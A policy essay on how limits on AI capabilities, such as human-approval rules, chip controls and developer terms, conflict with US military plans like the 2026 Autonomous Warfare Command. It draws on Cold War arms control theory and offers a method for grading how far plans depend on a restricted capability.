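# Reconciling limits on AI capabilities with military plans that rely on them

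## The conflict between AI limits and military plans

Governments and AI companies limit what AI systems may do, while armed forces write plans that rely on AI doing those same things. The United States moved in both directions in the autumn of 2026. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and other robotic systems throughout the US forces. The command is to open by 1 October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary law, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that President Trump and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed, at a meeting in Shenzhen, that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

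Whether limits on AI conflict with military plans depends on words that nobody has yet defined. Bessent described the understanding between Trump and Xi in more than one way, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second would let a general approve an operation and then leave drones to choose their own targets, while the first would require a person to take part in each of those choices. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, and they still have to settle which operations count as major. The Chinese account, in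 Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is less detailed. It says Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, with no mention of military use.

The American plans are no clearer. A drone that flies its own route but leaves the firing to an operator is autonomous in one sense, but an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The command could buy thousands of such drones without buying any autonomous weapons. Siegel's *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions* describes US Army leaders insisting that human judgement comes first, but this is evidence of what commanders say they want, not of how any given weapon works. The command and the understanding may therefore be compatible. They would conflict if the command's plans came to include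 weapons that could fight a major operation with no person approving anything, or if Washington and Beijing settled on the strict reading.

### Posture, plans and dependence

A capability restriction limits what an AI system can do or what people may use it for. Force posture means what forces a state has, where they are, how ready they are and what they are meant to do. A deployment plan is narrower and covers fielding or using particular systems by a given date for a given military task. Dependence is how badly such a plan would fail if it lost a capability, given the substitutes available in time.

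Defending a base against drones shows how these fit together. In the first seven months of the war with Iran, US forces in the region fired hundreds of expensive interceptor missiles at Iranian missiles and drones, and some attacks still killed US troops, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals*. Experts told the outlet that contractors would need at least three years to refill stocks of key weapons. Cheap guns that aim and fire themselves look attractive when interceptors are expensive and slow to replace.

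A hypothetical base expects raids of 60 drones, all arriving within five minutes. (All the numbers here are invented.) The base, its units, their state of alert and their task of guarding a shipping lane are part of the country's force posture. The deployment plan is to install, by June, guns whose software selects drones and fires without waiting for human approval. The government then adopts a human approval rule, which requires a person to authorise an attack and, in this version, to authorise each target separately. Three operators who need 20 seconds per target can approve 45 targets in five minutes, which leaves 15 drones. A missile battery with its own crew and 20 missiles, if it never misses, can shoot down those 15 but runs out during the second raid, with ten drones still in the air.

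On those numbers, the plan barely depends on automatic firing for a single raid, but depends on it heavily if the enemy returns the next day. Ordering more missiles does not help if they arrive in three years. A fourth operator would close the gap, since four people can approve 60 targets in the time available. So would a rule that let one person approve a group of targets, such as every drone in a given sector for the next five minutes. Against 600 drones the base would need 40 operators, so the strict rule would probably defeat the plan. The guns and their software are the same in all these cases, which differ in the size of the raid, the available substitutes, and whether the rule applies to each strike, to a group of strikes or to a whole operation.

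### Who sets the limit, and what it limits

Restrictions on AI come from treaties, national policy and the companies that make the models. The source matters to a military planner mainly because it determines who can change the restriction and how quickly.

States have not yet agreed on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The closest they have come is a process under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. In November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but no mandate to negotiate a binding one, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol.

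National policy moves faster. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. That restriction limits a rival's plans without reducing the capabilities of US forces. A government can also restrict its own forces by policy, and the US Defense Department has a standing policy on autonomy in weapons.

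Developer restrictions are limits that an AI company places on its own models through contract terms, built-in refusals, pauses or withheld releases. Contract terms were at issue in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Unlike the other limits, developer restrictions are not arms control, because a company's terms of service bind its own customers and place no obligation on the enemy. Arms control is restraint on weapons or their use that potential enemies agree on, or that one side adopts because it expects the other to hold back too. It can take the form of a treaty or an unwritten understanding between two presidents.

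In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre looked at agreements from the nineteenth century onwards and concluded that legal status had little effect on whether restraint held, while fear that the other side would respond in kind mattered much more. On that evidence, a planner should not dismiss the Shenzhen understanding merely because it is informal. Its vagueness is a bigger weakness, because neither side can tell what would count as a breach.

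The other way to sort restrictions is by what they limit:

- **Training.** Chip controls are the main example. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, while running the finished model takes far less, so Lamberth and Scharre argue that control over computing power works best at the training stage.
- **A model's abilities.** A developer may train a model to refuse any request for help with a biological weapon, whoever is asking.
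- **Uses.** In November 2024 President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. That closes one use to AI and leaves the technology alone.
- **Conditions of deployment.** The system may do the task, but only in certain places, or in a certain manner, or with a person's approval. Lamberth and Scharre suggest agreed rules for how crewless ships behave near other vessels. The rule at the imaginary base is another case.

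Limits on AI affect military plans at different times. A training limit does not affect models already in service, so it may disrupt a plan for five years ahead but not one for next year. An approval rule can stop a system on the day it takes effect, and people can lift it just as quickly. Strictness is therefore a poor starting point for judging how much a limit will disrupt a plan. A mild condition on a system that a unit uses every night may disrupt the unit's plans more than a severe limit on training.

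### Two directions of conflict

A restriction can arrive after a plan has come to rely on the capability. Lamberth and Scharre observe that it may be easier to ban weapons that militaries have not yet adopted and do not rely on for defence, and they expect military AI to become harder to regulate once forces have integrated it or used it in battle. The ban on blinding lasers came before armies had integrated them, and it has held so far. Drones, by contrast, already account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Most of those drones may not be autonomous, but a force that has seen figures like that will resist limits on the technology's further development.

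US forces increasingly rely on AI, although the available numbers measure this badly. The Pentagon says it has sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the number of AI users grew by about 1,420,000, or 1,775%, in a year, according to Siegel, which implies a rise from some 80,000 people to 1.5 million. Deliveries and user counts do not show dependence, since someone who drafts memos with a chatbot can go back to typing them. Vincent reports that each military department is phasing in new job specialities for autonomy, which is better evidence because careers and training courses are slow to undo.

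If the experts in Geneva use their full two years, their instrument will appear around November 2028, more than a year after the target date for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Any limit in it would come after the command already had a commander, a budget and written plans.

Planners can also write a plan that an existing limit forbids. Submarine warfare is the classic case. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before it sank a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at the start of the First World War, but found that a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. The rule was known before the campaign began, but it was based on a wrong guess about how submarines would fight, and a navy that followed it gave up most of what made submarines useful.

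Who should give way depends partly on whether the plan or the limit came first. If the plan came first, the planners acted in good faith and have a fair claim to an exemption (a use, place or system that the restriction leaves free) or to a phase-in, a delay that gives them time to field a substitute. If the limit came first, the planners should have to justify themselves, unless they can show, as the German navy perhaps could, that the limit was never suited to the weapon. The events of 2026 could fit either case. Hegseth announced the command before Trump met Xi, but its detailed plans will be written over the following year, with the understanding already in place.

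### Why AI is harder than missiles

Limiting one AI model may affect dozens of military jobs, whereas a treaty that removes a missile affects only the one job the missile does. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, has an AI strategy that covers warfighting, intelligence and office work. Its projects range from drone swarms and battle-management agents to a platform that gives staff access to generative models. If several of these projects use the same model, a restriction aimed at targeting may also take away a translation tool, and an officer asked "do you depend on it?" could honestly give different answers for different uses.

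AI can still be controlled. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity and think a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but they also point out that states have regulated specific products of general technologies, such as gas shells and submarines. Those rules often failed, but not because the weapons were hard to define. Limits on specific uses of AI therefore look more promising than limits on AI as a whole, and they interfere with fewer military plans.

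Limits on military AI are hard to verify because a weapon with AI can look exactly like one without it. One answer is to restrict features that an observer can see, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whether or not they steer themselves. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. A ban like this would disrupt military plans more, since a force would lose its remotely piloted drones along with the autonomous ones. Restrictions that are easy to verify tend to be broader than the danger that prompted them, so they conflict with more plans.

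Software also changes after delivery. A state could update a weapon as soon as the inspectors left, far more quickly than it could build another missile. Updates make planning harder for the restricted side too. A missile's range will be much the same in ten years, but an update may add an ability that planners hadn't counted on or remove one they needed. An estimate of how much a plan depends on AI may therefore be wrong within months.

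Private engineers build most AI, and the cost of training has concentrated the leading work in a handful of companies. Unlike a shell manufacturer, which has no say over where the army fires its shells, a company that hosts and updates its own model may keep considerable say over its use. It can restrict a capability even if no government has decided that it should. Substitutes do appear, and open copies of two well-known early models, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, came out after 14 and 15 months. Those examples are old and the lag may be quite different now, but a similar wait would be longer than the year the Pentagon has allowed itself to set up its new command.

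### The order of the work

A sensible first step is to identify which plans use the capability and what could replace it by the date that matters. Officials need this information to estimate the restriction's effect. At the imaginary base, the restriction meant either adding one operator or losing the base, depending on facts that were not in the text of the rule. With that estimate, officials can adjust the limit, the plan or both. They can seek reciprocity next, since a state has to know what it can safely give up before it bargains. If the rival accepts the same limit, the estimate may need redoing, because a smaller threat makes the plans somewhat less dependent on the capability. Finally, somebody with authority over both the restriction and the forces has to decide, and set a date for reviewing the decision. For AI that date should be early, and a major model update is a good reason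 to bring it forward.

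## Why arms control and strategy were meant to be planned together

Around 1960 a group of strategists began to argue that the same people should plan a country's weapons and the limits on them. Until then, most people who worked on disarmament had believed either that the superpowers must settle their quarrels first or that disarming would help to settle them. They saw military planning as separate from their work, or even opposed to it. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, and Morton Halperin made the best-known case for the new approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in the same year.

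### A war that neither side wants

Suppose two nuclear powers both prefer peace, but each could destroy much of the other's force by firing first. In a crisis, one might attack only because it feared the other was about to. Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, treats it as the early arms control writers' main subject.

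A hypothetical example shows how fear of attack can give a state reason to strike first. State A values continued peace at 0, striking B first at −60, and being struck first by B at −100. If A waits and puts the chance of an attack by B at p, its expected value is −100p, so striking first looks better to A once p exceeds 60%. In general, the threshold is (V − F) / (V − S), where V is the value of peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck first. If B's missiles become easier to destroy and F rises to −20, the threshold falls to 20%, and a nervous government might think an attack that likely during a brief crisis. If the missiles become so hard to destroy that F falls to −90, the threshold rises to 90%.

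B can protect its missiles by burying them in concrete, sending them to sea, or negotiating a limit on the accurate missiles A would need to destroy them. Burying missiles is ordinary military spending and limiting A's missiles is arms control, but both change A's calculation in the same way. A government that wants to avoid the war should therefore choose whichever works better or costs less. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described measures against surprise attack as compatible with national military policy, "not a renunciation of it".

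Strangely, this reasoning implied that B should want A's missiles to be safe too, since A has less reason to fire early if it expects its own force to survive. Jervis notes that the early writers rarely said outright that America would be better off if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy. The reasoning also implied that weapons that could hit cities but not missiles were safer, because neither side gained by using them first. The two sides might even agree to have more of certain weapons. Larsen and Wirtz write in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (2009) that many supporters of disarmament regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause.

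Jervis reduces the argument to two claims, that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common and that arms control and security policy do not oppose each other. The second depends on the first, because if everything that helped one side hurt the other equally, any limit an enemy would accept would be a bad one to offer. The argument also depends on a view of what armed forces are for. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1946 that their chief purpose had been to win wars but must now be to avert them. An officer who rejects that view will see little reason to make the enemy's missiles safer.

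### Three aims and a practical rule

Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it, and to limit its scope and violence if it came. They thought the aims of arms control and military strategy "should be substantially the same" (quoted in Larsen and Wirtz).

Bull's list of aims for arms control, as Larsen and Wirtz summarize it, begins much like Schelling and Halperin's. Arms control should improve international security, halt the drift to war, and free money that states would otherwise waste on armaments. His remaining aim is to stop preparation for war because it is morally wrong. A planner cannot judge a force by that standard, since every force is a preparation for war. Schelling and Halperin's list is more useful here because officials can apply all of it to a missile as well as to a treaty.

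Arms control planners need answers to some military questions. To reduce the risk of war, they need an idea of what deters the enemy. To cut military spending, they have to decide how much force is enough, and to limit the damage of a war, they need some knowledge of how the forces would fight it.

If a limit and a military plan serve the same aims but defeat each other, at least one of them is wrong. Officials should therefore not accept a limit until they have a plan that works under it, and they should not adopt a plan that defeats a limit they want to keep. Under the first rule alone, the armed forces could veto any limit by failing to write the plan. The second rule prevents this. According to Larsen and Wirtz, if American strategy called for weapons that a treaty restricted, the country would be less secure, and both the treaty and the strategy would lose legitimacy.

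Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia had a limit without a military plan that worked under it, and then adopted a plan that defeated the limit. The treaty barred the United States and Russia from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, while other countries went on building them. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, recounts in a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, that Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart in 2007 that he wanted such missiles in the south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The two governments tried to extend the treaty to all countries, but no others would sign. Edelman believes Russia decided around 2008 to develop forbidden missiles anyway, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia could have withdrawn openly, which would at least have let the United States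 adjust its own plans.

### What the critics said

In *How Arms-Control Doctrine Can Affect U.S. Strategy* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1962), General Smith, the U.S. Joint Chiefs' special assistant for arms control, objected that theorists had wrongly classed bombers as first-strike rather than second-strike weapons. The theorists reasoned that missiles could destroy bombers on their airfields, so a country that owned bombers would have to use them early, and an enemy that knew this might strike first. Smith thought this reasoning "may well have been responsible" for cuts to the B-70, a new bomber the Air Force wanted.

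He replied that many bombers would already be in the air by the time war looked likely, and that most of the rest could take off within fifteen minutes. Commanders could recall bombers but not missiles. He also pointed out that diplomats between the world wars had spent years trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones, and had failed because the difference lay in the owner's intentions.

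Smith offered no evidence about how officials had decided on the B-70, and he was an airman defending bombers, though he gave the article as his personal view. Fifteen-minute alerts also depend on good warning and quick decisions, which were what worried Schelling. But Smith was right that arms control ideas were shaping American forces without any agreement, so the Soviet Union had promised nothing in exchange, and that professional soldiers had written almost none of the studies. Both are complaints about bad joint planning, and they support doing it properly.

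Brodie returned to the subject in a 1976 article, in a quarrelsome mood according to Michael Krepon, who summarised it for the Stimson Center. Brodie wanted the aims of arms control to be consistent with one another, worth achieving and at least partly achievable. He thought war between the superpowers was already very unlikely and that arms control could do little to make it less likely. Arms control could make a war less destructive only if arsenals became very small. The remaining aim was to save money, and he considered the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences a good example because it spared taxpayers an expensive system that did not work well.

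The aims can conflict. Deep cuts would make a war less destructive but might make one more likely, because fewer missiles would survive a surprise attack. For example, an attack that destroyed 95% of a 1,000-missile arsenal would leave 50 missiles for retaliation, while one that destroyed 95% of a 20-missile arsenal would leave one. Reducing the risk of war can also conflict with saving money, since submarines are safer than silos but cost more. Judging a limit and a plan by the same aims therefore doesn't resolve conflicts between them until somebody ranks the aims. Larsen and Wirtz report that most analysts put preventing war first, and in practice that aim crowded out the others. Jervis has some sympathy for Brodie but suggests that arms control may have helped create the stability that Brodie took for granted.

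Colin Gray, a strategist who advised American and British governments, went further. In Edelman's summary, he argued that the states that most need arms control are the least able to agree on it, because the quarrels that made them arm also keep them from agreeing. He also argued that weapons do not cause wars, so controlling them will not bring peace. History partly supports him. The big reductions in nuclear weapons came only as the Soviet Union was changing from within, and Jervis, writing in 1991, also credited those changes more than clever negotiating.

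Schelling and Halperin anticipated this objection. They granted that armaments reflect existing conflicts but thought that the size and character of forces also worsen those conflicts by adding to each side's fears. Some evidence supports this view too. The superpowers signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still adversaries. Gray seems right about deep cuts but too pessimistic about narrow agreements on dangers that frighten both sides.

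Gray's other argument is harder to answer. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. That promise might not be credible if neither side could ever gain by striking first, so Gray thought too much stability was against America's interests. Arms control and military strategy would then conflict by design. Jervis answers that a limited war could always get out of hand, and that fear of this would restrain Moscow even if both sides' missiles were perfectly safe from attack. But he concedes that this reply fails if leaders believe that only superior forces deter, in which case arms control is pointless or even dangerous. He also accepts that against a very aggressive enemy, good military policy will often be bad arms control.

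Jervis also complains that the usual analysis compares striking first with striking second and ignores how a state feels about peace. If State A is so unhappy with its position that peace is worth −30 to it, while striking first is still worth −60, its threshold for striking first falls from 60% to about 43% without any change in weapons. The drop comes from A's unhappiness with its position, which limits on weapons will not fix.

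Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, tested the theory against the negotiations. Schelling had complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks", because diplomats haggled over numbers while better technology made a first strike easier. Cameron argues that this happened because stability had never been the only goal. American leaders also wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, to stop them spreading elsewhere, and to contain discontent with the Cold War at home and among their allies. The Soviet leaders shared many of these worries.

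Given those goals, some apparent contradictions look deliberate. The United States kept improving its nuclear forces while signing treaties, partly to reassure allies, who then had less reason to build their own bombs. During negotiations on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the United States let a plan for a jointly crewed NATO missile fleet lapse. In exchange, the Soviet Union stopped pressing for treaty language that would have banned an existing arrangement under which allied crews trained to deliver American weapons.

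Cameron concedes that the strategy looks much clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. This calls for caution because a historian who adds enough goals can make almost any pair of policies seem consistent. Officials who want to test honestly whether the limit and the plan are consistent should first write down their aims in order of importance.

### The Scowcroft Commission

In 1983 the United States made an unusually open attempt to combine a missile programme and an arms control policy in one proposal. Congress was reluctant to fund the MX (also called the Peacekeeper), a large new missile with many warheads, and wanted a better plan for where to put it. President Reagan appointed a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. In three months, the commission held 28 full meetings and consulted more than 200 technical experts.

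American missiles had become vulnerable. The Soviet Union had nearly 1,400 land-based launchers with more than 5,000 warheads, while the United States had 1,047 launchers with about 2,150. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) judged that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all the American silos with only part of their force, and that the United States could do nothing similar. The commission wanted arms programmes and arms control proposals to be "integrated and be mutually reinforcing", with stability as the main aim of both. Ranking the aims in this way answers part of Brodie's complaint.

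Their plan had three steps, which they called inseparable, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The Air Force would put 100 MX missiles into existing silos. Engineers would start work on a small single-warhead missile for possible deployment in the 1990s. American negotiators would seek treaties that counted warheads instead of launchers.

The commission's preferred weapon, a small missile with one warhead, made sense under a treaty that counted warheads instead of launchers, and it also made such a limit easier to live with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker must use two warheads on each silo. Those two warheads would destroy ten if the silo held a ten-warhead missile, but only one if it held a small missile. Small missiles are therefore poor targets and give the enemy less reason to strike first. But if a treaty allows each side 500 launchers, a side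 with small missiles gets 500 warheads and a side with large ones gets 5,000, so no planner would choose the small ones. Counting warheads removes that disadvantage.

The 100 large missiles fitted badly with the rest of the plan. They would go into silos that the commission itself considered vulnerable, and they would be more tempting targets than the older missiles they replaced. The commission's members argued that the Soviet Union might take more risks in a crisis if it could threaten the whole range of American targets without facing the same threat. The small missile and the promise of arms control also served a political purpose, because they gave members of the House of Representatives grounds to vote for the MX. At least 30 of them had to change their votes for it to be funded, at a time when support for a freeze on nuclear weapons was growing. The hope of a restriction therefore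 helped win support for a weapon, which is the reverse of the usual safeguards package, where governments promise weapons to win support for a restriction.

Reagan and Congress accepted the recommendations, as the *Executive progress report on small ICBM siting and basing options* records, but the steps soon stopped advancing together. In his letter to Congress (Reagan Library, 1983), Reagan proposed immediate production of the MX but only engineering design for the small missile, which might follow "if strategic and technical considerations warrant". By August, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1983) was denying claims in Congress and the press that the Air Force was undermining the small missile. Reagan also had to ask Congress to lift restrictions on the MX's 1985 funding, in *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile*.

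The Air Force fielded fewer MX missiles than the commission had wanted and never fielded the small missile. The START treaties did bring large cuts in warheads, after a detour at Reykjavik, where Reagan discussed giving up ballistic missiles altogether. Edelman attributes those cuts largely to political change in the Soviet Union, so the commission deserves only a little of the credit.

The commission's reasoning was better than its schedule, because the large missile, which suited arms control least, was ready first, while the small missile, which suited it best, came later and was optional. The commission called the steps inseparable, but that did not make any of them depend on the others. Congress might have linked them by releasing money for each batch of large missiles only when the small one passed a test or the negotiators proposed the new counting rule.

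### Applying the principle to AI

Henry Kissinger, a senior counsellor to the Scowcroft Commission, took up the subject again near the end of his life in *The Age of AI*, which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Gardels reports in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that the three men worry that rivals can no longer measure each other's strength. Cold War governments could count silos and ships, but nobody can count software that way, so each side will chase any advantage it can get.

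Their remedies combine strategy and restraint. They propose that rival leaders talk regularly, compare their military doctrines, and agree on ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis. They also say that defences will have to be automatic, but "without ceding the essential element of human control". Automatic defence is attractive because people are too slow, and they do not explain, at least in the passages Gardels quotes, how a person could control a defence that is fast enough to work.

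Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, called for the United States and China to cooperate, and asked among other things whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Kissinger wanted the two countries' leaders to start on an AI arms control regime at their San Francisco summit that autumn, according to The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*. Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, again recommended nuclear history as a guide, because nuclear weapons were the most recent technology to give governments the power to kill millions.

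Schelling and Halperin's argument requires a danger that both sides want to avoid and military forces that make it worse or better, so it can apply to AI even if AI does not resemble nuclear weapons. That comparison is disputed. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a split between people who find it helpful and people who think it distracts from what is new about AI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* proposes earlier information technologies as a better guide to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can).

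Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, applies the argument in the most detail. She takes from Schelling and Halperin the idea that arms control and deterrence serve the same security goals, and concludes that states should restrict the most destabilising uses of AI but not its development. One of her proposals is a mutual promise not to launch cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, because a state that suspects such an attack might fire its missiles before it loses the ability to. The promise would be hard to verify, so she would back it with the threat of a response in kind.

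Péczeli also draws a warning from the naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in 1921–22. Britain and the United States expected more agreements to follow and did not build even the ships the treaty allowed, which left them less able to deter Japan in the 1930s. A government that keeps to a limit can still fail if it has no serious plan for the forces the limit permits.

In 2024 she thought the conditions for arms control had been largely missing for fifteen years, and she wanted the United States to compete harder while it kept talking. The Shenzhen understanding, though vague, suggests that informal agreement was closer than she thought.

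### When one capability has many uses

The argument relies on a shared interest that exists only for some uses of AI. Washington and Beijing both lose if software starts a war that neither government chose. They have no common interest in limiting AI for translation or supply planning, where one side's advantage doesn't make an accidental war more likely. The argument therefore supports limits on particular uses much more strongly than a limit on AI in general, unless officials believe the technology as a whole endangers both sides.

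Applying the three aims to a limit on training large models also takes more work. At the imaginary base, the strict approval rule makes software less likely to start a fight by mistake, but it requires more operators and increases the danger in a very large raid. Officials can weigh those effects for one base, but for a training limit they would have to do the same for every unit that uses a large model or might later find a use for one.

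Taken literally, the demand for a plan that works under every limit would block any broad restriction on AI, because the armed forces could never finish all the plans. A more reasonable rule would require working substitutes only where failure would cause deaths or lose a battle, and allow some disruption elsewhere. The armed forces should have to name those cases by a fixed date.

The demand that no plan should defeat a wanted limit is harder to enforce. A plan for a missile that a treaty forbids is easy to recognise. An army that buys a model to sort drone footage has broken no rule against automatic attack, but the same model may be able to choose targets after an update. Smith's point that the purpose depends on the owner was debatable for bombers but fits software much better. If the army wants its rival to trust the limit, its plan has to keep the permitted use visibly separate from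 the forbidden one, perhaps by keeping the drone-detection software disconnected from the guns.

Schelling and Halperin could also assume that one government controlled both the weapons and the limits on them. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that leading AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states can write rules. Even if a government's defence and foreign ministries agreed on every detail, a company could remove a capability by withdrawing a model, or give it to a rival by releasing one.

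## Finding which plans depend on a restricted capability

Armed forces could look for the plans that a restriction would break by listing every system that contains AI. The list would be long and not much use, because it would show where the software is but not what would go wrong without it. It works better to start from a military task and work down to the software:

1. State the task precisely enough for an umpire to score it. "Defend the port" is too vague, but "stop 100 drones from hitting the port's fuel tanks, on any night from January 2028" will do.
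2. List the systems that the plan assigns to the task, including those without AI.
3. List what AI does in each system, such as steering, recognising objects, sharing data, choosing targets or firing.
4. Mark the functions that the restriction touches.
5. Estimate how well the force would do the task without them.
6. Estimate when a substitute would be ready, with trained crews, and compare that date with the plan's.

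Splitting a system into functions matters because most restrictions affect only some of them. Suppose an attack drone recognises vehicles on video, picks one to hit, and steers itself when the enemy jams its satellite navigation. A rule requiring human approval would affect only the choice of target. Export controls on chips would affect none of the three functions, though they may delay the next model of the drone.

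When a substitute will be ready depends on every step needed to prepare it. In a hypothetical case, officials need six months to sign a contract for extra missiles, the factory needs 14 months to make them, and crews need five months of training, three of which can overlap with production. The substitute is therefore ready after 22 months. If the plan takes effect in 18 months, the port has no cover for four months.

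Dependence is graded "none" if the force still meets the standard it set for the task, either without the function or with a substitute that arrives in time. It is "partial" if the force falls short of the standard but still achieves something useful, such as stopping smaller raids. It is "complete" if the task fails. Each grade applies only to one task, one restriction and one date, so the same gun may be graded "none" for guarding a depot in peacetime and "complete" for defending it in a war.

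### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The command that Hegseth announced in September is so far a plan for a headquarters. According to The Straits Times, the US military has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a particular region or kind of task. Hegseth wants another, led by a four-star officer, with some of the powers that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

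A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders are Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, and Owen West, who came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology. On 30 November they sent senior officials a timetable, which Vincent obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They would instruct the services on careers in robotics by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January. The command should be able to do at least some of its work by 1 October 2027.

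Accounts differ on how much of this needs Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires a statute, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers may need a new law. West and Strasiser write in their memo that if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

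Congress may well refuse to authorize the command. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a provision permitting a similar command in its draft of the annual defence bill, but the House had no equivalent. The Air & Space Forces Association objected in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) that the provision would greatly complicate developing robotic and autonomous systems. By December, support for the command in the final bill looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Senate draft would also require the Pentagon to have a review process for autonomous weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, so the same law could create the command and limit what it may field.

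The fate of the command matters less for tracing dependence than the services' own plans do. National Law Review expects the services to keep most of the money and do most of the buying. The day after Hegseth's speech, the Army ordered its staff to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and reconnaissance, and to field them by fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027. Those plans would survive even if the command never opened, and an approval rule would still affect them.

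Funding is a bigger uncertainty. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the Pentagon's earlier drone programme, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the request was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass budget measures without the other party's votes. But the Republicans' chances of passing the $350 billion defence package were disappearing by late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and Democrats take over both chambers on 3 January. A planner who counts on the forces that the whole request would fund is assuming a budget that Congress will probably not pass in that form.

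### What an approval rule would stop

The command's official mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, keep adapting them, and deliver "persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". Winning the cost exchange roughly means that a drone should cost less than whatever it destroys or forces the enemy to spend. No part of the mission requires a drone to attack without a person's approval.

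The budget is more specific. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides $53.6 billion for drones among five purposes. The grades below are rough judgements based on the overview's short descriptions. They assume the strict rule, under which a person must approve each strike.

| Purpose | Request | Dependence on attacking without approval for each strike |
|---|---|---|
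| Supplying drone units in wartime | $13.5 billion | None |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion | Partial |
| Training, staff and exercises | $4.3 billion | None |
| Defence against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | Partial, or complete in very large raids |
| Buying drones | $16.9 billion | Partial, or complete where jamming cuts the link to the operator |

A third of the money is for supply and training, which involve no decision to attack. A search for the word "autonomous" would have counted all of it.

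Drone defence has the same difficulty as the imaginary base, where three operators could not approve enough targets in five minutes. The department wants to protect more than 250 sites. If each site needed four operators on duty at all times, and each post took five people to fill around the clock (both numbers are invented), the strict rule would require 5,000 operators. The US armed forces have more than a million people and could supply that many. Raids ten times as large would require 50,000.

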